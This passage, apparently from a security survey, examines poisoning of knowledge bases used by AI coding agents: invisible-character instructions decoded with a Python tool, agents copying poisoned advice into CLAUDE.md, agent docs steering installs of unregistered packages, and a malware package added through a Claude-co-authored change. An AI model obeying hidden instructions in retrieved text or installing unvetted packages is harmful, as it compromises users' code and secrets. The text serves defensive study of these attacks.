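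An agent that can run code can use it to read text that people cannot see. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026) hid instructions in trivia questions using invisible characters. Across all conditions, Claude Opus 4 followed them 6.7% of the time without tools and 51.1% of the time with a tool for running Python, which it could use to decode them. Most of that increase depended on hints in the prompt. Without hints, no model followed the instructions more than 11% of the time, so an attacker who controls only a retrieved document would probably have little success. In RAG-Pull, by contrast, the invisible characters only have to mislead the retriever.

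If an agent has copied a poisoned entry's advice into CLAUDE.md, later sessions will read that advice even after the operator has cleaned the knowledge base. Agents copied the advice in 132 of Shmueli's 240 runs.

It is much less clear how agents' own searches affect the retrieval condition. An agent can reword a query, open the official documentation and compare several sources, all of which might help it avoid a poisoned entry. But it also reads more files, which gives an attacker more chances. In the tests above, the hostile text was in a file the agent would load anyway, in the project it was setting up, or in a guide the user had requested. None of these tests measured how often an agent searching freely would choose a poisoned entry over clean ones.

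### Attacks on real victims

As of early December 2026, no attacker has been publicly confirmed to have corrupted a victim's code by poisoning an RACG knowledge base, though two events come close.

*Your supplier's docs now tell your AI what to install* (Heaton, 2026) describes a field test by Alon Hertz, who scanned 6,214 websites of defence contractors, Fortune 500 companies and large technology firms. On these sites, Hertz found 120 documentation files for AI agents that pointed to unregistered packages or web domains and contained 227 installation commands in total. After Hertz registered some of the names, dozens of installations followed. The packages' logs showed that the installations came from Claude, Codex and Nous Research's Hermes.

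The companies were real, but the packages were harmless and nobody had poisoned the documentation. The test also can't be used to calculate a success rate, because nobody knows how many agents read the same files without installing anything.

The other event involved real malware. *Claude adds malware to crypto agent*, Pezo's report for the security company ReversingLabs, describes a package that was presented as a data validation tool but stole secrets. It entered a cryptocurrency trading project on 28 February 2026 through a change co-authored by Claude Opus, and it gave the attackers access to users' wallets. The Hacker News (2026) reports that ReversingLabs linked the campaign to the North Korean group Famous Chollima. It also reports that the malware was a dependency of another package, so someone who checked only the package named in the project could have missed it.

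ReversingLabs believes the attackers wrote the outer package's documentation to make language models likely to recommend it, according to an article reposted on longform.social. The article describes a legitimate hackathon project in which Claude Opus co-authored the change that added this package. If the agent chose the package after reading that documentation, the attack worked much like ImportSnare. But the project's history shows only that Claude helped make the change. A developer could have asked for the package by name, and only a record of the session could show what the agent read before adding it.
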